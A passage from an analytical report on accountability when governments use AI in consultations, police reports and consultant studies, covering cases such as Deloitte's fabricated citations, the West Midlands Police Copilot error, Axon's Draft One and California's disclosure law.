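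When American agencies make regulations, they must consider and respond to significant public comments, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a relevant point that could require a change to the rule. A single letter from an engineer may qualify, and an agency may find only one point to consider in 50,000 copies of a campaign email.

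In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused enforcement of an air pollution plan against the states and companies that had challenged it. The Court thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a concern about whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. Ranking themes by frequency could easily hide a concern like that under a heading such as "cost" or "fairness between states".

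A sorting tool could still help an agency meet this duty by grouping identical emails, so that staff have more time for unusual ones. The "golden insights" feature in the Department for Transport's tool is meant to do something similar. But the agency must answer the points people raise, not just count how many people raised them, so someone has to understand each point.

Even a successful challenge may achieve little for the person who brings it. In the Haringey case, the council consulted residents about reducing their council tax relief without properly explaining the alternatives. The Supreme Court declared the consultation unlawful but thought it would be disproportionate to make the council consult again.

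### The Carltona principle and software

UK law often gives a minister a power that an official then uses. The courts accepted this in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the Second World War, an official had signed an order to take over a food company's factory. The company argued that the commissioners who legally held the power had never considered the matter themselves.

The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision counted as the minister's. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, said that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one personally. He also relied on the constitutional principle that ministers answer to Parliament for what their officials do. If a minister left an important matter to someone too junior, Parliament could hold the minister to account for that choice.

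Under the Carltona principle, an official acts for the minister because they hold a post in the department, act under the minister's authority and can exercise judgement. Software holds no post and has no authority to exercise, so only part of this reasoning applies to it. A minister can still answer to Parliament for choosing a poor tool, just as for choosing an unsuitable official.

Parliament has also legislated as if the Carltona principle did not cover computers. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament would have had little need to say so if Carltona already allowed it. The section is evidence of what Parliament assumed in 1998, but it does not settle whether the principle covers language models.

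Most government reports do not raise the problem, because an official considers the tool's output before anyone uses a legal power. It could arise when a statute requires a minister to consider representations and an official only forwards a tool's conclusions. The department might then be unable to show that anyone entitled to act for the minister had considered the representations. In Pintarich, the lack of a human decision helped the Australian tax office, but it could harm a UK department's case if a claimant argued that nobody had lawfully exercised the power.

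### The disclosure rule in the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Many government reports would fit this description. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers public authorities as well as companies.

Under a large exemption to the rule, an organisation need not disclose anything if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This is sensible because readers of a properly reviewed report know whom to hold responsible, and a label on every document in which AI suggested a sentence would soon mean little.

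The exemption rewards organisations for assigning responsibility, but it also gives them a reason to do the least that counts as review. The Article does not define how thorough the review must be. Suppose three ministries each publish a ten-page summary written by a model. An official at the first spends a day checking the summary against its sources, an official at the second skims it in ten minutes, and nobody at the third reads it. The third ministry must disclose its use of AI. If the skim counts as review, the other two need not, and readers cannot tell which of their summaries was checked thoroughly.

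It also allows an organisation to hold editorial responsibility, so a ministry can qualify without naming an official. The European Commission's first draft of a code of practice, published in December 2025, proposed that organisations relying on the exemption document their review and identify who held editorial responsibility. A regulator could then have asked for evidence, although readers would still have seen no label.

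The rule works better when a model drafts text than when it sorts responses. If a model assigns 50,000 responses to themes and an official writes "nationalisation was the most common theme", the published sentence may contain no AI-generated text, even though the claim depends on the model. A report can also disclose its use of AI correctly and still be wrong, for example by citing articles that do not exist.

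Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. For a ministry in a country that exempts them, bad publicity would be a bigger concern than a fine.

### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

Political consequences can come much faster than a court ruling. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. The group relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose material referred to a past match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

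The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that AI was not to blame and that the mistake came from a Google search. On 12 January 2026, he wrote to the committee to correct this because he had since learned that the match came from Microsoft Copilot.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's evidence for the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood. He found several inaccuracies and confirmation bias, meaning that the force had favoured evidence for a conclusion it had already reached. Mahmood told the Commons on 14 January that the police had overstated the threat from Maccabi supporters and understated the threat to them. She said she no longer had confidence in Guildford, but only the local police and crime commissioner could dismiss him. Guildford retired two days later.

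The match Copilot invented was one fault among several, and if the force had already made up its mind, it would probably have recommended the ban anyway, so it would be wrong to say that the Copilot error cost Guildford his job. Guildford was himself responsible for his incorrect answers to MPs. He had not put the match into the file, but he assured a parliamentary committee about where it came from without establishing the facts.

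The committee is a good example of a forum in Bovens's sense, even though it could not remove Guildford. It questioned him, exposed an account that turned out to be false, and supplied public evidence that others could act on. A court reviewing the ban would have had less reason to ask which program produced the mistake, because it would have been deciding whether the ban was lawful.

### Who bore the consequences

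HHS temporarily lost control of its new policy, but the organisations whose grants it had cancelled and the teenagers they taught lost the most. Cooper did not need to identify who had written or checked the citations, because the lawsuit was about what the agency had done. Courts can hold an institution responsible for its reasons without finding out who supplied them. This protects junior staff from being scapegoated, but it can also mean that nobody inside the agency has to explain how the citations came to be included.

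In Birmingham, the most senior person, Guildford, left, while in South Africa the department suspended two officials over its draft AI policy and the minister stayed. Guildford had given MPs a false account in person, and Mahmood could rely on an independent inspector's findings. In South Africa, the department itself decided whom to suspend first. The difference had little to do with who had used the AI tool. Officials who investigate their own department have an obvious reason to blame more junior staff, so the outcome may depend heavily on who conducts the first inquiry.

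The people affected by the mistakes gained little from either route. Guildford retired more than two months after the match the supporters had missed, and the Haringey residents won a declaration but no new consultation. A fine under the AI Act would go to public funds. When a contractor refunds a government for a faulty report, the money goes to the department that published the report rather than to the people it misled.

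## Reports and tools bought from outside firms

When a government buys a report from a consulting firm, the firm makes most of the interpretive choices and decides which AI tools its staff use. The firm's staff prepare the text, a partner signs it, a department accepts and pays for it, and the government publishes it. Each of these parties can easily catch some mistakes but not others.

| Who | What they can readily check | What they may not know |
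|---|---|---|
| Consultant using the tool | The output against the material they gave it | What colleagues change later |
| Partner who signs for the firm | Which tools staff used, and whether anyone checked the results | Whether each cited work supports the text |
| Department that accepts the report | Whether references exist, and statements about its own systems and legal history | Which tools the firm used, unless the firm discloses them |
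| Minister or agency that publishes it | Whether officials tested the report before accepting it | How the firm reached a particular finding |

Departments often hire firms because they lack the staff or expertise to do the work, so they cannot repeat all of it. They can still look up the references, but each person who handles a report may assume that someone earlier has already done so. In 2025, two governments published reports by the consulting firm Deloitte that cited nonexistent works.

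### Deloitte's review of Australia's welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework automates penalties in the welfare system. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the system behind it was working as intended. The department published Deloitte's 237-page final report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in the Deloitte report, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. He first noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university. He had never heard of it, and the title was outside her field. Rudge alerted the media, and on 22 August a journalist asked the department about two books that Crawford had never written. The report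 cited one of them on five pages.

The journalist also asked about an article by Terry Carney, which the report cited under the wrong title to justify a point about modular software design. In the article, Carney argued against excessive conditions on welfare, so the citation would not support the point even with the correct title.

Rudge was more worried about an invented quotation from a federal judge, because the report was effectively an audit of whether the department was complying with the law. Deloitte later admitted that its summary of Deanna Amato's lawsuit against the Australian government also contained errors. Government lawyers could have checked that summary against their own files.

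In a letter to the Department of Finance, which manages the contract arrangement used for the review, Deloitte explained how it had used AI. The employment department had agreed to let the firm analyse computer code with a ChatGPT-based tool that ran on the department's own system. Deloitte's staff had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to "complete and format citations".

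Deloitte's phrase "publishing related tasks" makes this work sound more clerical than it is. Shortening an account of a court case requires interpretation, and a model that completes a citation may invent the missing details. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the false books, so the model may have turned the posts into books. The report also gave page numbers for the books, and anyone who checked a blog post would have noticed that it had no such pages.

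Deloitte told Finance that staff had reviewed the output from MyAssist and corrected some errors but missed others. In an October apology letter to the employment department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if somebody reviewed the text, but not properly.

Deloitte also told Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. But Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary in the employment department, wrote that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references and had never told her department that AI was responsible. She asked Deloitte to correct its letter to Finance.

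### What the corrected report disclosed

Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September, and the department published it a week later. The new version disclosed the use of AI. In its covering letter, Deloitte said this disclosure covered the code analysis that the department had agreed to. It mentioned no added disclosure about the citations or the court case, where it had told Finance that AI caused errors. A reader could therefore wrongly blame the code analysis for those errors.

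Deloitte also emailed the department copies with the revisions marked, under the subject line "Not for distribution", while the public got a copy without the markings. In the updated *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), which accompanies the report, Deloitte wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations.

That is plausible for findings that came from examining the code, since a false footnote does not change what a program does. But Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review behind this assurance, and Deloitte mentions no outside check in its letter. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists another corrected version on 3 February 2026, which suggests the firm's review missed some errors.

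### How much Deloitte repaid

Sources disagree on the size of the refund because some confuse it with the whole fee. The fee was about A$440,000, which the Associated Press converted to US$290,000 in an article that Castanet carried. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, an investigation by the Canadian news outlet The Independent, then gave US$290,000 as the refund.

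The employment department's records give the correct figure. On 8 September 2025, Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax. A month later, Finance told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Greens were campaigning for a larger refund, but their figure matches the one in Rishniw's letter. This is about 22% of the fee, or roughly US$64,000 at the exchange rate the Associated Press used.

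The size of the refund depended on the payment schedule, not on the harm the errors caused. If half the fee had been due at the end, a refund of the final instalment would have been A$220,000. Deloitte could also lose future work worth far more than the refund. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that in December Finance was reviewing the firm's place on the government's list of approved suppliers.

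### The health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Independent's investigation, published on 22 November 2025, was about another Deloitte report. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid about C$1.6 million for a 526-page health workforce plan, which it published that May. The province was short of nurses and doctors (Fortune, 2025), and the plan advised it on how to recruit and keep them.

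The Independent found at least four citations to papers that did not exist or appeared not to. One supported the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training replacements. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor whom Deloitte cited as an author, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and had never had the financial data for one. Another citation linked to an article on a journal's website, but the article was about something else.

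Deloitte told the Canadian Press, in a story carried by CKOM, that it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations", not to write the plan. This does not explain what evidence the consultants had for their claims. They could have cited financial evidence that retention payments save money if they had it. If they asked a tool to find support for a claim they had already written, the false citation hid their lack of evidence.

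The province asked Deloitte to review the whole document, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. Deloitte corrected a few citations and stood by its recommendations. In March 2026 the province was still considering whether to seek compensation, and the provincial accountants' body was investigating the firm.

The province's contract with Deloitte, signed in 2023, contained nothing about AI. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a policy issued a month before the plan's release, lists consultants and vendors among the people it is meant for. But a government cannot normally add duties to a signed contract just by publishing a policy.

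The new contract terms address that gap. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that the province changed its contract templates on 2 December and added new bidding forms in January 2026. The template now makes a supplier's work subject to the AI policy. Bidders must declare every way they intend to use AI or machine learning. The province can assess the risks at any time before or after awarding the contract, and can require a supplier to switch off AI functions immediately.

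### What contracts can require

Australia's Department of Finance also updated the forms that agencies use to hire consultants, so each agency must now either consent to the use of AI or refuse it. If the agency consents, the bidder must explain which systems it will use, how, and to what extent. The firm may then use only the systems the agency has approved, and it must check their output and keep detailed records of their use.

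The table considers how much similar terms would have helped with Deloitte's Australian report.

| Contract term | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Declare every intended use of AI | Failing to mention the citation work would have broken the contract, not just Deloitte's internal policy |
| Use only approved systems | The department could have refused the citation work or asked how Deloitte would check it |
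| Check AI output | Probably little, since Deloitte said that staff had already reviewed it |
| Keep detailed records of AI use | The department could have found out which footnotes had gone through a tool |

The law firm Mallesons advises agencies to consider whether suppliers should seek approval for an AI system as a whole or for each use of it. The Deloitte case is a reason to require approval for each use. An agency that had approved ChatGPT as a whole when the supplier needed it for code analysis would also have approved it for the citations, without considering the risk of invented references.

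The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns agencies that refusing AI altogether could make a project slower and more expensive. Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University in Newfoundland, told the Canadian Press that governments should assume consultants use AI and should expect better reports in return for the time it saves. A contract could require the firm to spend some of that time checking its sources.

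A buyer can also ask for copies of the cited works with the relevant passages marked. The new Australian terms require firms to keep records of how they used AI, according to Finance's summary, which does not mention delivering them with the report. If Deloitte had had to supply the relevant pages of Crawford's book, someone would have discovered before publication that the book did not exist.

Some findings cannot be checked from references alone. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), a contractor's report for the Australian government on technology that checks people's ages, opens by concluding that age checks can be done "privately, efficiently and effectively". To check that conclusion, officials would need the test results. They would also need to know how many mistakes the contractor would accept in a system it called effective.

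Oberon Review reports that Australia's AI plan for the public service promised a clause making contractors fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used in their development or delivery". This would stop a firm from blaming the tool. HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) points out that fabricated sources are a known and foreseeable risk of AI, so a firm could hardly claim to be surprised by them.

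Even if a firm makes a general promise of responsibility, it and the department can still disagree about what it agreed to do. In the original *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte described its services as "advisory in nature" and said it had not followed Australia's auditing and assurance standards. A department that wants to rely on a report's references could ask the firm to promise specifically that every cited work exists and that someone at the firm has confirmed that it supports the text.

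Repayment terms work best when the agency still holds some of the money. Finance's guide recommends milestone payments, which a firm receives as it completes each stage. An agency could make the final payment large and release it only after its own officials have checked a sample of the sources. The employment department had to ask for its money back because it had already accepted the report and paid.

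### What a contract cannot transfer

A department can recover money from a firm for a bad report, but it becomes responsible for the contents when it publishes the report. The employment department had started work on the urgent problems that Deloitte identified in the penalty system. If one of its changes relied on a misreading of the law, people could lose benefits they were entitled to, and Deloitte's refund would not restore them. The department would have to find and correct the affected decisions.

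A department also cannot rely on the firm alone to decide whether a report's conclusions still hold. In both Deloitte cases, the firm checked its own report and said its recommendations stood. Deloitte knew the work best, but it also had the most to lose from finding otherwise. An official or outside expert with no stake in the report could trace the few most important recommendations back to their evidence without repeating the whole project.

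Supplier terms also do nothing about mistakes that officials add after delivery. The Education Accord, a separate plan for Newfoundland and Labrador's schools, also contained false citations. Its authors, Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, said the errors were probably added inside government after they submitted their draft. The Independent reports that the education department appeared to confirm this when it called the AI-generated citations unacceptable and promised strict review of AI use within government. Comparing the submitted draft with the published version would show which references officials added and protect the authors from blame for them.

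### When an agency buys the tool

Responsibility is divided differently when an agency buys an AI tool for its own staff to use. The vendor chooses the model and default settings and decides when to update them, while the agency chooses the task, supplies the material and decides whether to use the result. The Digital Transformation Agency provides a contract template for buying AI systems and advises agencies to adapt it to the risks of their planned use. The agency has to make these changes because a vendor with many customers may not know that one of them will use the tool to brief a minister.

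Suppose a department uses a commercial tool to summarise 10,000 responses in batches of 100. Halfway through, the vendor changes the default summary length from 300 words to 150. The later summaries leave out more, so an objection that appears mainly in the later batches may look less common than it is. If the contract required notice of the change and the vendor gave none, the vendor should answer for that, but the department is still responsible for the report, including its comparison of batches summarised at different lengths.

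The department needs to know which version of the model processed each batch, what default instructions and limits applied, and when the vendor changed any of them. It also needs test results on material like its own, because a tool that scores well on news articles may still handle angry letters about hospital parking badly. The contract should let the department keep using one version until the job is finished. If a vendor will not agree to this, officials can still use the tool to find relevant responses, but they should base the report on their own reading of them.

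## Records and disclosure that show who made each choice

Suppose an MP asks the health department why its report counted 900 people under "difficulty getting an appointment". A year has passed, the official who approved the theme list has changed jobs, and the supplier has replaced the model. The department can find out who merged the two complaints only if it kept the right records at the time.

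### Six records to keep

| Record | Question it answers | What the department cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents as received | What did people write? | Whether the theme was fair |
| Tool and model version | Which system produced this? | Whether a fault found later affected the report |
| Prompts and settings | What did staff ask the tool to do? | Whether an instruction led to the merger |
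| Untouched output | What did the official first see? | Whether the tool or a person made the choice |
| Reviewer's changes | Who altered what? | Which person made a later choice |
| Approval | Who adopted the result, and when? | Who has to explain it |

When a published report contains a merged theme, the tool may have produced it and an official accepted it, or an analyst may have combined two themes from the tool's list. The report would look the same either way. The tool's original output and the record of changes show which happened, but the original output is easy to lose because officials often edit it directly.

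Running the tool again cannot prove what the official saw, because the second list may differ from the first.

The record of changes also cannot show whether a reviewer considered a theme that she left unchanged. A brief note explaining why she kept it would be better evidence, but she could write notes only for the few most important themes.

### The EU's Digital Fairness Act consultation

Between July and October 2025, the European Commission invited comments on its planned Digital Fairness Act, meant to update EU consumer law on problems such as addictive design and misleading influencer marketing, and received 4,325 responses. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to sort these responses so that a reader can trace each topic back to a respondent's exact words.

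About 94% of the responses were short comments typed into a web form, which went to the model whole. The others included PDF attachments, some many pages long. Software converted these attachments to text, removed headers and other clutter, and split the text into paragraphs. The model, GPT-5 nano, then read one passage at a time. It could use seven preset topics or propose a new one, and it had to copy at least one supporting quotation for each topic.

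A dashboard displays the results. Someone who wants to know what people meant by "Digital Ownership", one of the new topics, can open the quotations, the paragraphs they came from and the full submissions. The dashboard also gives the model's name, its settings and the time of the run.

The system assigned 15,368 topic labels, supported by 20,951 quotations. Bertaglia and colleagues compared every quotation with its source paragraph and found an exact or close match for 99.1%. The remaining 190 or so may have been made up.

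The 99.1% is a good result, but it measures only whether the quotations are real, not whether the topic labels are right. For example, the model could quote "I paid for this game and they switched it off" perfectly whether it labelled the comment "Digital Ownership" or "Unfair Contract Terms". The researchers left a systematic evaluation of the topics for future work.

The comparison also used the converted text, not the original PDF. If the software read a two-column page straight across, it would have joined unrelated half-sentences, and a quotation could match that text exactly even though the organisation never wrote it. The researchers consider errors at this stage among the most serious and hardest to repair.

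### Why a point is missing

The system records some of its omissions well. Before the model sees a paragraph from a PDF, the software gives it a score:

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × share of letters − 0.35 × penalty for digits

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the model normally receives only paragraphs that score at least 0.50. A short recommendation such as "Ban loot boxes for children" might get 0.1 for length and 0.9 for letters, which gives 0.46, so in a long position paper it might never reach the model. Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the score works badly for tables and brief recommendations. But the system keeps every skipped paragraph with the reason it was skipped, so an official can review them and lower the threshold.

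There is no explanation when the model returns nothing for a passage, which happened with 33.6% of the passages it received. This may have been correct for many of them, since the prompt told the model to ignore signatures, job titles and procedural text. The researchers suspect that this instruction contributed to the figure, but they cannot tell which passages it accounts for. About 3% of submissions ended up with no topic.

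An official can still use the log to decide where to look. Reading 200 of the passages in which the model found no topic would show roughly how often it had missed something. This check would not reveal omissions from passages that did produce a topic. If a paragraph makes three points and the model extracts one, the record shows a topic with a genuine quotation but doesn't show that the other two are missing.

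The system is better at showing which labels were merged. The model invented 1,458 labels for new topics, and the researchers reduced these to 224, using software and some manual review. The originals included the near-duplicates "Payment Processor Censorship", "Payment Processor Gatekeeping" and "Payment Processor Pressure", though "censorship" is a stronger accusation than "pressure". Readers can switch between the original and merged lists and judge the mergers for themselves. With a similar display, the health official could have seen that her heading covered two complaints.

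### Draft One and the disappearing draft

Police reports need more detailed records because a court may need to know whether an officer or a machine wrote a particular sentence. Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States, makes Draft One, which turns the audio from a recording into a draft report that the officer edits and signs.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a digital rights group that opposes police use of AI to write reports. Its July 2025 investigation found that Axon's Draft One saved neither the original draft nor the officer's edits. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed a statement about it, but not what the draft contained. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

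Another Axon manager argued that nobody expects officers to save every draft they type in a word processor, but officers write those drafts themselves. With Draft One, a sentence such as "the subject made a threatening gesture" could come from the officer or from the model's guess about the audio. Without the saved draft, a dishonest officer could blame the model for a false statement, and an honest officer whose report contained a model error could not prove it.

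### What California now requires

California passed SB 524 in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The law, now California *Penal Code section 13663*, covers AI systems that write police narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation.

Every such report must name each AI program used and state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The law defines the first draft as the initial version "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement.

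Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that lets American agencies keep the original draft. The table compares the product with the law.

| Record | Does California require it? | Does Draft One keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI, and which recordings | Yes | Yes |
| Officer's spoken or typed notes for the draft | No | No, only whether the officer supplied any |
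| First AI draft | Yes | Only if the agency turns the feature on |
| Later edited versions | No | No |
| Officer's signature | Yes | Yes, as a typed name |

An early version of the bill from the California Legislature (2025) would have required agencies to keep every draft. Keeping only the first draft is a reasonable compromise, because anyone can compare it with the signed report and see everything that changed. But if a supervisor also edited the text, readers cannot tell who made each change.

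The missing notes are a bigger problem. Officers can add details before Draft One writes the narrative, and it includes them. If an officer types "he reached for his waistband", the sentence appears in a draft that legally counts as the work of AI alone. A defence lawyer comparing the two versions could wrongly conclude that the model supplied it. To prevent this, an agency would have to save the notes itself.

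An agency can also break the law by choosing the wrong setting. One option deletes the draft along with the recording, and Axon warns agencies to leave it off if they keep recordings for less time than reports.

A signature is weak evidence of careful review, so Draft One offers two extra checks. It can insert absurd sentences that the officer must remove, such as one stating that rock-paper-scissors decided the suspect's fate. This tests whether the officer read the text, but not whether they would notice an error such as a wrong street name. It can also require the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer could meet this requirement by rearranging a paragraph without correcting anything.

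Most Californians will never see the notice or the draft because, as EFF points out, the state exempts police narratives from public disclosure. The records mainly help people involved in a case, such as defence lawyers and judges.

### The UK's transparency standard

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common form for publishing information about the algorithmic tools they use. DSIT's record for Consult, for example, has a short first part that explains what the tool does and whom to contact. A longer second part describes the owner, suppliers, model, data, risks, human review and appeals.

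The form lists who is responsible for the tool, in this case the director of the Incubator for AI, but not who made the choices in a particular report. A respondent to the water review could not use the form to find out who had approved "holistic water management" as a theme, or how many responses that person had read. On human review, DSIT states only that civil servants working on the consultation review and critique the analysis.

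A record also has to stay current. In May 2026, a year after publication, the Consult record still listed the tool's phase as "pre-deployment" and described a limited number of test users. The team was still calling its work a test, so "pre-deployment" was defensible. The description of users was harder to defend, because 125 reviewers had by then checked the tool's output on the benefits consultation alone.

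The Consult record has no field for the text of the prompts, although the Incubator for AI has published its code elsewhere. The missing field matters more for the Home Office's asylum tool, because the department has refused to release that tool's prompt. Even a complete entry in the same format could leave outsiders unable to see what the model is instructed to look for, and claimants would not learn from it that the tool had summarised their own interviews.

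In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that the public often does not know which systems are in use or whether officials have repurposed them. He proposes that government authorise each use of a tool separately. If it also published each authorisation, a reader could look up Consult's use in the water review instead of a general entry for the tool.

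### What Ontario's auditor found

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a programme for buying AI scribes, tools that listen to medical appointments and write the notes. A provincial agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 suppliers after asking each to process the same two simulated recordings.

Notes from all 20 systems contained errors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented information, such as a finding that there were no masses, which nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Supply Ontario had given accuracy only 20 of 530 points and set no minimum score for it, so a supplier could score zero on accuracy and still reach the 371 points needed for approval.

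Two recordings are too few to estimate how often each system makes mistakes. The test also had a record-keeping problem because the suppliers produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They declared that they had not edited the notes, but a supplier could still have run a recording several times and sent the best result. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended live demonstrations in future.

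Doctors had guidelines telling them to review the notes, but they did not have to confirm in the system that they had. A note that a doctor had checked could therefore look the same as one nobody had read. The auditor recommended making users confirm their review. The confirmation would identify who had adopted the note, though a doctor in a hurry could confirm without reading it.

The audit also found that government staff mostly used AI on sites where the province could not track their work. Between April and August 2025, Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only approved generative AI website, accounted for about 6% of their use of popular generative AI sites. The ministry could see which sites staff visited and how much data they sent, but it did not monitor what they did there. If someone used an unapproved site to draft part of a report, the government would probably have to rely on that person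 for the prompt and the original output.

Copilot Chat keeps data more secure, partly by deleting prompts and responses after a certain time. This helps protect privacy, but officials who use it for a report need to save the exchange elsewhere before it is deleted. The ministry told the auditor that it had since blocked high-risk AI websites and that Copilot Chat had reached about 23,000 monthly users. The auditor has not verified these claims.

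### General and specific notices

The health department could disclose its use of AI with a general notice: "AI was used in preparing this report." It could also publish a specific one: "A language model sorted 10,000 responses into 40 themes. Two analysts read 500 responses chosen at random and changed six themes. Nobody checked the labels on the other 9,500 responses. The head of primary care policy approved the list of themes."

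Readers of the general notice cannot tell which findings depended on AI, so they might distrust a table that an analyst compiled by hand, or trust a theme count that nobody checked. The specific notice shows them where to be careful. An MP or journalist can also test its claims by asking for the 500 responses or a list of the six changes, so the department can publish it safely only if it has kept the records.

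California's notice names the AI program, but its phrase "either fully or in part" applies whether the officer rewrote most of the draft or changed nothing. EFF reports that Utah requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification of accuracy. Readers can learn even less from these about what the officer changed.

A notice that specifies one use of AI can also mislead if it omits another, as the disclosure in Deloitte's corrected Australian report appears to have done.

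### How readers respond, and the case against disclosure

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept any narrative written with AI help, however carefully the officer had checked it. The office had legitimate concerns about the available products, but a blanket refusal gives officers a reason to hide their use of AI.

Evidence about the general public is less direct. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites a UK survey in which 72% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and reports that most people are uncomfortable with its use in decisions that affect their lives. These attitudes to AI don't show how a notice changes someone's view of a particular report. A department could test a notice's effect by giving different groups the same report with no notice, a general notice or a specific one. If the specific notice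 works as intended, its readers should be more cautious about the unchecked findings without losing confidence in the rest.

Critics can argue that disclosure makes readers trust a careful department less, while a department that conceals its use of AI loses no trust. This argument is strong against general notices, because readers cannot use them to tell careful use from careless use, but it is weaker against specific ones. Readers who learn from a specific notice that nobody checked the labels behind a count have a good reason to trust the count less.

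Another objection is that keeping drafts is a burden. Staff time and the risk that somebody could leak personal information matter more than storage, which is rarely a problem because even the longest setting in Draft One produces only about 800 words. Axon's "disclosure headaches" are real too, because lawyers have to find old drafts and hand them over. But those drafts may be the only way to show who introduced a false statement. A department can limit the risks by restricting access to the drafts and deleting them when it no longer needs to keep the report.

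Many people will also ignore a notice that appears on every document. The exemption in the EU's Article 50(4) reduces this problem. Mackenzie-Gray Scott adds that members of the public should not have to recognise and challenge harmful systems themselves, so a notice cannot replace an auditor or regulator.

A disclosure can help an agency find its AI-assisted reports, even if most readers skip it. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the end of each AI-assisted report. When EFF asked for those reports, staff searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such requirement and told EFF they could not produce a list.

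## A reporting process with a named owner for every judgement

A department can more easily record who made each choice if it decides before the work starts who will make it and what they must check. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), which accompanies the AI policy the state adopted in June, is one of the clearest official statements of a reviewer's responsibility. It treats review as complete when a responsible person confirms that the output is factually correct, appropriate for its use and "something they are willing to stand behind". Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me".

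### What Oregon's standard leaves open

The standard requires both checking the output and approving its release, so a signature without a check does not meet it. Agencies must document what reviewers have to check, who may do it and who gives final approval. They need to log reviews only where they think it appropriate.

Oregon's worked example is a low-risk internal use that does not affect anyone's rights. The reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, paying most attention to names, dates, amounts, citations and conclusions. For repetitive work, such as converting scanned pages to text, checking a sample may be enough. Agencies can often rely on approvals they already use, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket.

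This rule is proportionate for an internal note, and officials are more likely to follow a rule that adds no paperwork. It would protect a consultation report much less. Oregon's list covers only what appears in the output, so a reviewer could verify every date in a summary without noticing that the summary omitted a common complaint. Oregon also sets no limit on how much one person may review in a day.

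The standard applies whether or not the signer could have known about a mistake. The health official who had half an hour to approve 40 themes could have honestly made Oregon's statement, because her screen did not show that one heading combined two complaints. But her being willing to take the blame would not have helped the patients who could not use the booking form.

Oregon plans stricter rules for higher-risk uses, but many details are still in development. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026) lists the review document among materials that "may be required or used", so it is unclear when an agency must complete one.

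### How Australia and New Zealand assign responsibility

Australia requires agencies to name the people responsible for AI use in advance. The second version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. It requires each agency to have at least one accountable official, who answers for how the agency carries out the policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* also requires each AI use within the policy's scope to have an "accountable use case owner", who assesses its likely impact and monitors it. The agency records the owner's name and email address in an internal register.

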